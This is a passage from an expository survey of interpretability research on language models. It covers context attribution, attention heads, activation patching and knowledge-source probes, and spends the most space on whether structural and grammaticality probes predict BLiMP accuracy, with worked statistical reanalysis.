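A model can also use both sentences and still take a shortcut. The swapped sentences McCoy and colleagues used to test their BERT copies come from HANS, a test built to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" keeps every word but changes the meaning. On ordinary data, the shortcut works well when it applies. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed roughly 96% of the time.

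The BERT copy that got every swapped sentence wrong presumably had to use the premise to notice that the words matched, so a score for each word might have shown heavy use of all the right words, even though the copy was not sensitive to their order. Shuffling the words would be a better test, because a model that compares only sets of words gives the same answer whatever their order.

### Several words with the same information

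Sometimes a model doesn't use an expected word because another word gives the same information. In a biography that begins "Ron Masak is an American actor", the first name, the word "actor" and a later "he" each indicate that the next pronoun should be "his". In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi collected biographies with two to six such cues and examined only the pronouns that the models predicted correctly.

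They measured cue use with Value Zeroing and checked the results with a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and also tests the effect on the prediction. They ran the model on the text with all the genders reversed and saved the value vectors. Then they ran it on the original text, replaced one cue's value vector with the saved one, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

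Both methods showed that BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. However, when the only cues were a first name and a surname, replacing the first name mattered more for GPT-2. This makes sense, since surnames seldom show gender.

Measuring only how much GPT-2 used the person's name would therefore have given low scores, even though GPT-2 answered every item correctly. The later cue may also have carried information from the name, because GPT-2 had already mixed earlier words into the vector for "he". Raw attention weights and rollout scores were not clearly higher at either end of the text, so the result also depended on the measure.

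A model may also have learned the relevant fact during training, which makes the text redundant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of documentation that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model can answer correctly without the documentation, a deletion-based method scores that sentence near zero, as leave-one-out did in the museum example.

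To study this under controlled conditions, they assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six passages. Three came from a collection they then used for fine-tuning, and three from a collection they left out of it. They scored the passages with ContextCite and three other methods on three models, before and after fine-tuning.

The rankings changed considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and differences in the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest values are close to chance.

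Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the highest-ranked passages mattered for accuracy, using the model before fine-tuning. They compared accuracy with all six passages, with none, with only the top passages, and with everything except the top passages:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

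Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right with no passages, 80% with all of them, 70% with only the top passage and 75% with all the others. The top passage then has a utility of 30/40 = 0.75 but a removal impact of only 5/40 ≈ 0.13. The top passage alone is enough to answer most of the questions that need a passage, but the other passages can usually replace it.

The real results had this pattern. On Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first had a utility of 0.57 but a removal impact of 0.07, so it would look almost useless if measured by deletion alone.

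In a last test, Trinh and colleagues tried to tell from the scores which passages the model had seen in fine-tuning. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test was nearly impossible for these methods because it included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so none of the six was necessary, whichever collection it came from.

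They argue that a supporting passage should get the same score whether or not the model already has the information. That is reasonable if the aim is to find evidence for an answer. But ContextCite measures how a passage affects a given model's response, so a low score is accurate if the response would be the same without the passage. The score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant.

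### Attention that doesn't decide the answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose answers appear word for word in a supplied text. To compare answering from the text with answering from memory, they altered the texts in two ways. In one version, they replaced the true answer with a similar but false one, for example by writing that the Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, is in Africa. If the model answered "Africa", it must have used the text. In the other version, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to recall "Antarctica" from memory.

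They then looked for each task's circuit, the set of components that performs the task, by patching in activations from a run on an unrelated input and measuring how much this disrupted the answers. The two circuits had little in common. Patching about ten attention heads was enough to eliminate nearly all of the answers from the text, whereas answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and on feed-forward blocks.

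One head in the text circuit put most of its attention on the answer in the passage. It did so reliably enough that Basu and colleagues used it alone to show users where an answer came from. But when the model answered from memory, the head still attended to the place where the answer should have been. A researcher who looked only at this head would have wrongly concluded that the text supplied the answer.

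Only a dash was left in the text to find, so this is not quite a case of a model finding an answer and not using it. A further experiment suggests that the head's output was too weak to determine the answer. Basu and colleagues multiplied the highest pre-softmax attention score in the text by ten in the three most important layers. By their count, the model then followed the text on 92% of the questions.

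Training can also change how attention to a word relates to a model's answers. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They asked 15 models to label nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with other nouns in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the text. They measured how much more strongly each model preferred the correct label the fourth time than the first.

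Most base and instruct models gave extra attention to a noun's earlier appearances. In base models, more of this attention correlated with a larger improvement in log-probability. In instruct models, the correlation was below 0.12 in absolute value and not significant. Ren and Wang also switched off the ten heads whose attention best predicted the improvement. In the base version of Llama 3, the improvement fell from 6.89 to 2.62 units of log-probability, compared with 6.12 when they switched off random heads. In the instruct version, it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97.

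Repeating a noun could even do harm. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots but left the nouns in place, base models still improved slightly, but seven of the eight instruct models did worse on nouns they had already seen. These results measure how strongly a model prefers the right label, which can change a good deal without changing whether the item counts as correct. They still give a reason not to assume that a link between attention and performance in a base model will hold in its chat version.

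### Close attention to a false claim

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found a case where more attention went with more errors. They asked ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 500 true and 500 false claims. The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false.

For the false claims, they measured what share of attention the last token of the prompt gave to the claim, averaged over every head in every layer. Here are four of the ten models:

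| Model | Share when correct | Share when wrong | Wrong answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 292 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 318 |

The claim's share was higher on wrong answers in all ten models. The difference was significant in all but Llama 3.2 3B, and it remained so after Nguyen and Salim controlled for the length of the claim. The shares are much less informative about which model is better. The two Llama models at the bottom of the table gave the claim similar shares, but one made 23 mistakes and the other 318.

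The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. Many models checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, received a garbled claim about the First Crusade, corrected the name of the pope and the religion of the land's rulers, and answered no. Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort 9,000 pieces of this reasoning. Where the reasoning included fact-checking, only 25.1% of the answers about false claims were correct, compared with 75.8% where it did not.

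Changing the instructions gave stronger evidence. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3%. It rose to 80.7% with instructions not to check facts and fell to 37.2% with instructions to check them. The models could evidently answer the question, but they often judged whether the claim was true instead.

So the models may have attended to the claim in order to reject it. Attention weights are never negative, and they can be equally high whether a model's answer agrees with the claim or contradicts it. Similarly, in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake," a head might attend to "Cheryl" so that a later layer can rule it out as the subject of "bake." Heavy attention to "Cheryl" would then be a sign that the model was handling the sentence well.

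Nguyen and Salim also tested whether attention to the claim caused the errors. While the model wrote its answer, they lowered the claim's attention scores by a fixed amount before softmax. Lowering them by 2, for example, would cut a head's attention to the claim from 20% to about 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. The model's accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%.

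None of the other nine models clearly benefited. Three already averaged above 94% across true and false claims, so they had little room to improve, but three Qwen models scored between 57% and 65% and still hardly changed. In those models, either the extra attention was a side effect of fact-checking or the claim influenced the answer in another way. The second explanation is quite possible, because the intervention didn't change attention within the prompt, so other tokens' hidden states still contained information about the claim.

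Averaging over all the heads makes this harder to settle. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and the average share of their attention on the claim rose by 0.6 percentage points on wrong answers. Every head may have attended to the claim slightly more, or about six heads may have gone from ignoring it to attending to nothing else. A single head like the one Basu and colleagues found could switch completely from one word to another and change the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. If a few heads do the fact-checking, lowering attention in every head is a crude way to stop it.

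### When the right source does help

Some evidence links accuracy to using the right information. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had taken an answer from its memory or from the supplied text. To get examples of each, they picked names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could produce them without the passage. They removed the names it could produce from the passages, so that those answers had to come from memory, and left the other names in.

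On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Brink and colleagues also ran a check much like the hypothesis-only test, using classifiers that were given the passage but not the model's hidden states. These scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues, but far too few to explain the probes' success.

They also tried to make the probes fail by placing the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. A simple linear probe still scored 0.72, while a more complex one dropped to 0.54, close to chance. The complex probe had scored slightly higher on the original data, so it had probably learned to detect when the answer appeared in the text.

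The success of these probes doesn't contradict the failure that Trinh and colleagues reported. Deletion compares outputs, which may be identical whichever source the model uses. A probe uses hidden states, which can differ even when the answer is the same.

Brink and colleagues then examined how the source the model used related to whether its answer was correct. For questions the model could already answer, they supplied a random, irrelevant paragraph, so memory was the right source. For questions it could not answer, they supplied the relevant paragraph. When the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to 70% more common than when it indicated memory. When the model needed the text but relied on memory, errors were about 30% more common. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first case and about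 26% in the second.

The first increase is surprisingly small, because an irrelevant paragraph doesn't contain the answer, so nearly every answer that a model takes from it should be wrong. If all of them were wrong, a 70% increase would mean that the model was also wrong 59% of the time when it used its memory, on questions that it had answered correctly without any paragraph. It seems more likely that the probe mislabelled some answers. It attributed 92% of the answers in this condition to memory, so a few mistakes among the remaining 8% would weaken the comparison a lot. Many errors also occurred when the source was right, since a model can recall the wrong fact or take the wrong name from the right paragraph.

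### Pronouns in translation

Translation provides a test in which the relevant word is outside the sentence. To translate "It is bright" into German, a model must identify the word that "it" refers to, called its antecedent, because German uses "sie" for a lamp and "er" for a star. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) examined how nine language models and two older translation systems use such context.

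The overall translation quality of EuroLLM-9B, a model trained on 35 languages, hardly depended on the context. It scored 86.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, when given the preceding sentences of an English talk and their German translations. It scored 85.7 with sentences from a different talk, 85.2 with random tokens, and 85.8 with no context. Mohammed and Niculae take such stability as a sign that the best translation models don't use context properly. But the score without context shows that most of these sentences can be translated by themselves, and a good translator should ignore random tokens. Llama-2 7B, by contrast, fell from 81.2 to 42.6 when random tokens replaced the real context.

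Pronouns are a fairer test because choosing the right one requires context. Mohammed and Niculae replaced each antecedent with a word of a different gender and counted how often the models still produced the originally correct pronoun. The language models' accuracy started between 26% and 40% and fell by about 4 to 11 percentage points. This suggests they used the antecedent to some extent, but a model that always followed the antecedent's gender would have lost nearly all of its correct answers.

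Like the hypothesis-only models, NLLB, an older translation system from Meta, did well without the necessary information. It chose the correct French pronoun 64% of the time from the sentence alone, while guessing between two pronouns would be right 50% of the time. Mohammed and Niculae suspect that its training data included the test.

They then measured how much the antecedent contributed to the pronoun. They used two attribution methods, one that deletes parts of the input and one that extends ALTI to the model's output scores. For any set of tokens S, they calculated an attribution percentage:

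attribution percentage of S = 100% × (sum of the scores of tokens in S) / (sum of the scores of all input tokens)

If "lamp" has a score of 2 and the other tokens have a total score of 18, its attribution percentage is 2/20 = 10%. If a longer instruction adds tokens with a total score of 20, the percentage falls to 5%, although the score of "lamp" hasn't changed. A low percentage can therefore mean that a model uses the antecedent less or that it uses everything else more.

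Mohammed and Niculae ran this analysis on five models. The two that were best at translation overall, EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, gave the antecedent the lowest percentages with both methods. Mohammed and Niculae recommend training translation models to focus on the relevant context. But TowerInstruct produced the correct pronoun most often, at 30.7% in German and 39.5% in French, and EuroLLM came third in German and second in French.

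TowerInstruct also gave the highest percentage to the context as a whole, and its prompt contained extra instruction tokens, which may have reduced the antecedent's share. The study compared only five models, and the differences between them were small, so it cannot show that a lower percentage is harmless. Still, the model with the best pronoun accuracy was among those that seemed to use the antecedent least.

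## Does grammatical structure found inside a model predict its grammar scores?

A model can use the right words and still get the grammatical relations between them wrong. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", one of BLiMP's agreement items, "vase" comes right before the verb, but the verb must agree with "prints". Linguists represent such relations as trees, and researchers have often trained probes to find these trees in a model's hidden states.

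Finding grammatical structure inside a model may be a poor guide to how well the model handles a construction. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on how transformers handle syntax. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, and that rate hardly differed between areas of grammar. Models' median accuracy on the BLiMP benchmark varied more, from above 85% for every kind of agreement to below 75% for quantifiers and several other areas. This evidence is not conclusive, because the review counts papers, and researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

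*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately probes could recover syntax trees from 32 models, and tested whether the models whose trees were recovered more accurately also scored higher on BLiMP.

### Reading a tree from hidden states

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In the example, "The" and "vase" attach to "prints"; "of" and "every" attach to "vase"; and "prints" and "Nina" attach to the root, the verb "aggravate". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Vase" is next to "aggravate" in the sentence but two links from it in the tree, while "prints" is one link away.

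The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for these distances in a layer's hidden states h. It multiplies the difference between two words' hidden states by a matrix B and takes the squared length of the result:

predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Training changes B but leaves the model alone. It looks for the B that minimises the average error over all pairs of words in a sentence, added up over the training sentences:

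error for a sentence = average over i and j of |true distance(i, j) − predicted distance(i, j)|

To turn the distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on. It skips any link that would close a loop and stops when all the words are connected. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. Its score, the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of true links it contains, leaving out punctuation.

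Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 1.1 between "prints" and "vase", 1.3 between "vase" and "aggravate", and 1.6 between "prints" and "aggravate". The program links "prints" to "vase" and "vase" to "aggravate". It then skips the correct link between "prints" and "aggravate" because adding it would close a loop. If everything else is right, the tree contains five of the six true links and scores 83%. But the missing link identifies the verb's subject, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the probe found the link that agreement depends on.

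Agarwal and colleagues trained two other syntactic probes. One is Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal structural probe, which has the same target and score as the original structural probe but replaces B with a rotation followed by a separate rescaling of each coordinate. A penalty during training keeps the first step close to a pure rotation. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that this probe recovered trees about as well as the original and was less prone to memorising the training trees.

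For each word, the head-word probe computes a distance to every other word and to an artificial root, and it is trained to choose the true head from these candidates. Direction now matters, because the probe must find that "prints" attaches to "aggravate" and that "aggravate" attaches to the root. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words, including punctuation marks, whose head the probe identifies correctly.

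Agarwal and colleagues trained their probes on 39,831 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of analysed text, with trees supplied by an automatic parser called Stanza. They subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. They trained a structural probe and a head-word probe on every layer of every model and, for each probe, kept the layer that did best on the Treebank's test sentences. In most models the best layer was in the first half. Training the orthogonal probe on every layer would have taken too much computing, so they trained it only on the structural probe's best layer.

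A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, even if its trees had nothing to do with its accuracy. To check for this, they added a control probe whose task involves no syntax. It takes pairs of words with the same part of speech, such as two plural nouns, and learns to make the distance between their hidden states match the distance between their GloVe vectors. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The control probe's score is the rank correlation between its predicted distances and the GloVe distances.

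They also checked whether the control probe ignored context. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of 500 words, using the word in different ways, such as a window that a cat sits by and a window of opportunity. A word's hidden states varied across its ten sentences, but hardly varied after the probe projected them. The variance would also fall if the projection only shortened every vector, so this check is less conclusive than it seems.

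### The regression

The 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. They included 21 decoders, which read from left to right like GPT-2, seven encoders, which see the whole sentence at once like BERT, and four versions of Google's T5, which combines the two designs. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probe's score over BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They then fitted a straight line across models:

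BLiMP accuracy = β0 + β1 × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β1 | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe score is 10 points higher is, on average, 1.3 points more accurate. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. Adjusted R² subtracts the share expected by chance, so it can be negative. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if probe scores and accuracy were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

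None of the syntactic probes reached that threshold. The control probe did on the layers chosen for the head-word probe, but the link was weak. Adding the control to the structural probe's regression barely changed the result, with the structural probe's slope falling to 0.109 (p = 0.214).

Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the analysis for 13 areas of grammar (the original BLiMP paper has 12). Because running 13 tests makes a false positive more likely, they raised the p-values to compensate. Only anaphor agreement, which concerns pronouns like "themselves", remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative.

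They think the anaphor result is probably spurious. Nearly all the models were between 93% and 100% accurate on these items, so there was little variation to explain. The control probe, which contains no syntax, also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle", with an adjusted R² of 0.299. They argue that a single significant result for a syntactic probe therefore means little.

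The second reason isn't very strong. Choosing between "broke" and "broken" depends largely on knowing individual words, which GloVe represents. The control probe also failed to predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to that regression left the structural probe's slope unchanged at about 0.17. The control probe therefore doesn't explain the anaphor result, though that result may still be a fluke.

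### What 32 models can rule out

The paper claims in its title that probing "fails to explain" performance, and concludes that probing does not predict it at all. A non-significant result can't establish that by itself, because the sample may have been too small to detect a link. A confidence interval helps to distinguish that case from one where no link exists.

For the structural probe, the first step is to undo the adjustment to R². With n = 32 models and one predictor:

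R² = 1 − (1 − 0.049) × (n − 2)/(n − 1) = 1 − 0.951 × 30/31 ≈ 0.080

The slope is positive, so the correlation r is the positive square root, about 0.28. The standard method for an interval, due to Ronald Fisher, converts r to a quantity z that has a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.28/0.72) ≈ 0.29

standard error of z = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√29 ≈ 0.186

95% interval for z = 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.186, or −0.07 to 0.65

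Converting back gives an interval for r of about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no link or a fairly strong one. Even for the head-word probe, where the estimate is zero, the interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.35.

If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 32 models would find a significant result only about 38% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 85 models. For single areas of grammar, correcting for 13 tests raised the threshold, so the strongest correlation had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. Binding, which concerns what a word like "himself" can refer to, had a correlation of about 0.45 with the structural probe's score, with a corrected p-value of 0.106.

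The directions of the slopes support Agarwal and colleagues better than the p-values do. If more recoverable trees generally raised grammar scores, most of the slopes should be positive, including those too small to be significant. With the structural probe, seven of the 13 slopes were positive and six were negative. The correlation for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a word that the reader can fill in, was about −0.46.

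Several features of the sample could also have hidden a link. Overall BLiMP accuracy ranged only from about 78% to 86%, while the average in the papers that Graichen and colleagues reviewed was 72%. A narrow range usually lowers a correlation. Suppose a wider group of models had accuracies u times as spread out, with the same underlying relationship. A standard correction gives the correlation in that group:

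r(wide) = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

With u = 2 and r = 0.28, this comes to 0.51. That result assumes the estimate of 0.28 is right, which is far from certain. Adding much weaker models to widen the range would also cause a problem, since larger models may do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

Models from the same family are not independent, because they often share training data and design. The 32 models come from 13 families, including five versions of Llama and four each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. In the extreme case where each family counts as a single model, n would be 13 and the interval would widen to about −0.32 to 0.72.

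Mixing encoders and decoders adds variation that may have nothing to do with trees. Graichen and colleagues ran a regression on published BLiMP scores and found that left-to-right models scored 8.9 points lower than models that see the whole sentence, for the same amount of training data. That gap is about as large as the full range of accuracies in the study of 32 models. The scoring rule also differed. Encoders don't produce a left-to-right probability, so Agarwal and colleagues scored them with pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

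Finally, each probe score came from a single layer. In the 3-billion-parameter T5, most layers scored low, but layer 13 scored above 70%. A model that scored equally high in twenty layers would look the same in the regression. Grammar scores could depend more on whether a tree is still recoverable in the layers that determine the output than on how recoverable it is in the best layer.

### Sentence by sentence

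A weak relationship across models could hide a strong one within each model, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared individual sentences. They picked four sets of sentences on which earlier models had done badly. In two of the sets, a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb, and the researchers checked whether the structural probe had identified the subject-verb link. The other two contained sentences like "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", where the crucial link is between "who" and "disliked".

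They had to discard some sentences because the grammatical standard behind the trees doesn't always link the words that agree. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", it attaches "plays" to "alarmed", although "plays" agrees with "have". This left 236 and 345 pairs in the agreement sets and 972 and 885 in the others.

On three of the four sets, the probe's result and the model's answer disagreed about 40% to 60% of the time for most models. That is, the probe found the link but the model preferred the ungrammatical sentence, or the probe missed the link but the model was right. This looks like chance, but the rate of disagreement is a poor measure of how two outcomes are related. Here are invented results for 100 sentences:

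| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe found the link | 40 | 0 |
| Probe missed the link | 40 | 20 |

The two outcomes disagree on 40 sentences, but finding the link still helps predict whether the model is right. The model is right every time the probe finds the link and only two thirds of the time when it doesn't. Disagreement can also be low when the outcomes are unrelated. If the probe and the model were each right 90% of the time, independently, they would disagree on only 18% of sentences. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the link, as in the table, would better show whether the link predicts accuracy.

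The structural probe also uses a hidden state that a decoder computes only after predicting the verb. The probe compares the hidden states of "prints" and "aggravate", but the decoder gives "aggravate" its probability from the hidden state of "vase". So if the probe finds the link in one of the 21 decoders, it shows that the model connected the verb to its subject after reading the verb. The model may or may not have used the same connection to predict the verb.

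In another test on whole trees, Agarwal and colleagues compared the average UUAS of sentences from pairs a model got right with the average from pairs it got wrong. They did this for each of 32 models on each of BLiMP's 67 sets. The trees were significantly better on the pairs the model got right for at least five models in only eight sets, and for no models in 41 sets.

This result is harder to dismiss than the regression, because each comparison involves up to 1,000 sentences from one model. But a model that is 99% accurate gets only about ten pairs wrong, which leaves few errors to compare. Most of the links in a tree are also irrelevant to any given item, as with "Nina" in the sentence about the vase. And the probe was applied only to the grammatical sentence, whereas the model's answer depends on the probabilities of both sentences in the pair.

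### Probing for grammaticality itself

A model could also register that a sentence is ungrammatical without having a tree that a probe can recover. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this in 25 decoders with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used mass-mean probing, which is about as simple as a probe can be. They took the hidden state of a sentence's final punctuation mark in the last layer and subtracted the average hidden state for that mark. Then they computed the difference between the average of the grammatical sentences and the average of the ungrammatical ones:

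θ = mean(grammatical) − mean(ungrammatical)

The probe classifies a new sentence with hidden state x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. With two coordinates, suppose the average hidden state is (1, 0.2) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.2) for ungrammatical ones, so that θ, the difference, is (2, 0.4). A sentence at (0.3, −0.5) scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. Because the probe only subtracts one average from another, it can learn little grammar itself. If it works, that is mostly because the hidden states already separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

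Li and Kim computed θ from 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and repeated this 100 times with different samples. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, which has quite different sentences. They counted a probe as successful on one of BLiMP's 67 sets if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model, Pythia 14M, and on 94.0% in the largest, Qwen3-14B.

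A probe can meet this standard with modest accuracy. If the shuffled probes get 50%, a probe needs only 55% to succeed. In five of the models with the strongest signals, the successful English probes averaged 66.6%.

To compare the probe more fairly with BLiMP's usual scoring, Li and Kim also counted how often θ · x was higher for the grammatical sentence in a pair. By this measure the probe was up to 13.4 points worse than the model's own probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. The probe's advantage had a correlation of 0.791 with the logarithm of model size. The probe did better in nearly every model on some sets, and the probabilities did better on others.

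The 0.791 shouldn't be compared with Agarwal and colleagues' 0.28, because it relates the gap between two scores to model size, while theirs relates a probe's score to accuracy. The gap could grow with model size whether the link between probe score and accuracy is positive, negative or absent.

### Could the probe be reading probability?

Models usually give grammatical sentences higher probabilities, so a grammaticality probe might succeed by detecting improbable text. The hidden states do contain information about probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained another probe to predict a sentence's average log-probability per token from the hidden state of its last token. In six models, this probe accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation in that average.

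Li and Kim tested this explanation by reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. They computed θ from grammatical sentences among the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences among the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would learn from these examples that improbable sentences are grammatical, and so do badly on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose. When they instead chose examples that strengthened the usual relationship, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Reversing the relationship turned many successful probes into failures only in the smallest models.

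This is good evidence that the probes don't simply track how probable a whole sentence is. They might still detect a sudden drop in probability at a single word, which the experiment didn't control for. A sentence made of common words can have a high total probability even if one word, such as "bakes", is very unexpected.

They also tested whether the probes detected oddness in general. Probes trained on grammar succeeded on only 11.2% of tests of other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 55.9% of tests of grammar. In another experiment, they computed a direction φ that separated sentences by one of these other properties and removed it from θ:

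θ(new) = θ − ((θ · φ)/(φ · φ)) × φ

The new probes did about as well as the old ones. Probe accuracy fell to chance when an average of other grammar directions was removed instead, which confirms that the subtraction can destroy a signal that is present.

### How both results can be true

One study looked for syntax trees, which record which words belong together, while the other looked for θ, a boundary that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without showing their structure. Li and Kim write that the link between this boundary and syntactic structure has not been established. They suggest testing whether ungrammatical sentences lack recoverable trees.

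The two teams also asked different questions. Li and Kim found a distinction within most models, while Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between models on one measure correlate with differences on another. A measure can be far above chance in every model and still fail to predict which model is best.

If all 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* relied on their trees and had about equally good ones, the regression would find no link between probing accuracy and performance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that, since probing accuracy doesn't predict performance, there is no need to ask whether models use the structure that probes find. Only an intervention could answer that question. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which amplifying three attention heads in Pythia 1B improved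 or maintained its accuracy on BLiMP's filler–gap items, the kind with "what" or "who" and a missing object.

Timing also limits what Li and Kim's probes can explain. A decoder's probability for a sentence is complete once it has predicted the final full stop from the token before. The probes read the hidden state of the full stop itself, which the decoder uses only to predict what comes next. That state could not have contributed to the BLiMP score, so the probes may be right on pairs where the probabilities are wrong without any contradiction.

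Neither study compared probes for grammaticality with BLiMP accuracy across models, but the figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They trained a probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, together with copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They applied the probe to the last token at the layer where it worked best, usually a middle one. Its results on BLiMP pairs are shown below, next to those from the models' log-probabilities per token. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

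| Model | Accuracy by probability | Accuracy by probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79–80% | 80–81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 84–85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77–78% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 86–87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 88% |

The probe did better in every model, but the models' ranking by probe result is almost the reverse of their ranking by BLiMP score, with a correlation of about −0.9. Six models from three developers are far too few to conclude that models score lower when a probe can read grammaticality from them more easily, and the two Gemma models account for much of the pattern. Scoring by log-probability per token may also affect some models more than others. Still, the probe did best in one of the two models with the lowest BLiMP scores, so it would have been a poor way to predict which of the six would score highest.

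## When do internal measurements predict accuracy?

Syntax probes did not reliably predict which models score well on BLiMP, but other internal measures have predicted accuracy better on other tasks. Some predict which of several models is most accurate, and others predict which questions a single model will get right.

### Comparing numbers in different notation

Small language models struggle with questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" but make no mistakes when both numbers are in the same notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,600 such questions, with one solved example in each prompt. They also trained a linear probe to predict which number was larger from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The last two columns below come from a later experiment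 in which they fine-tuned the models on this task.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
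| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

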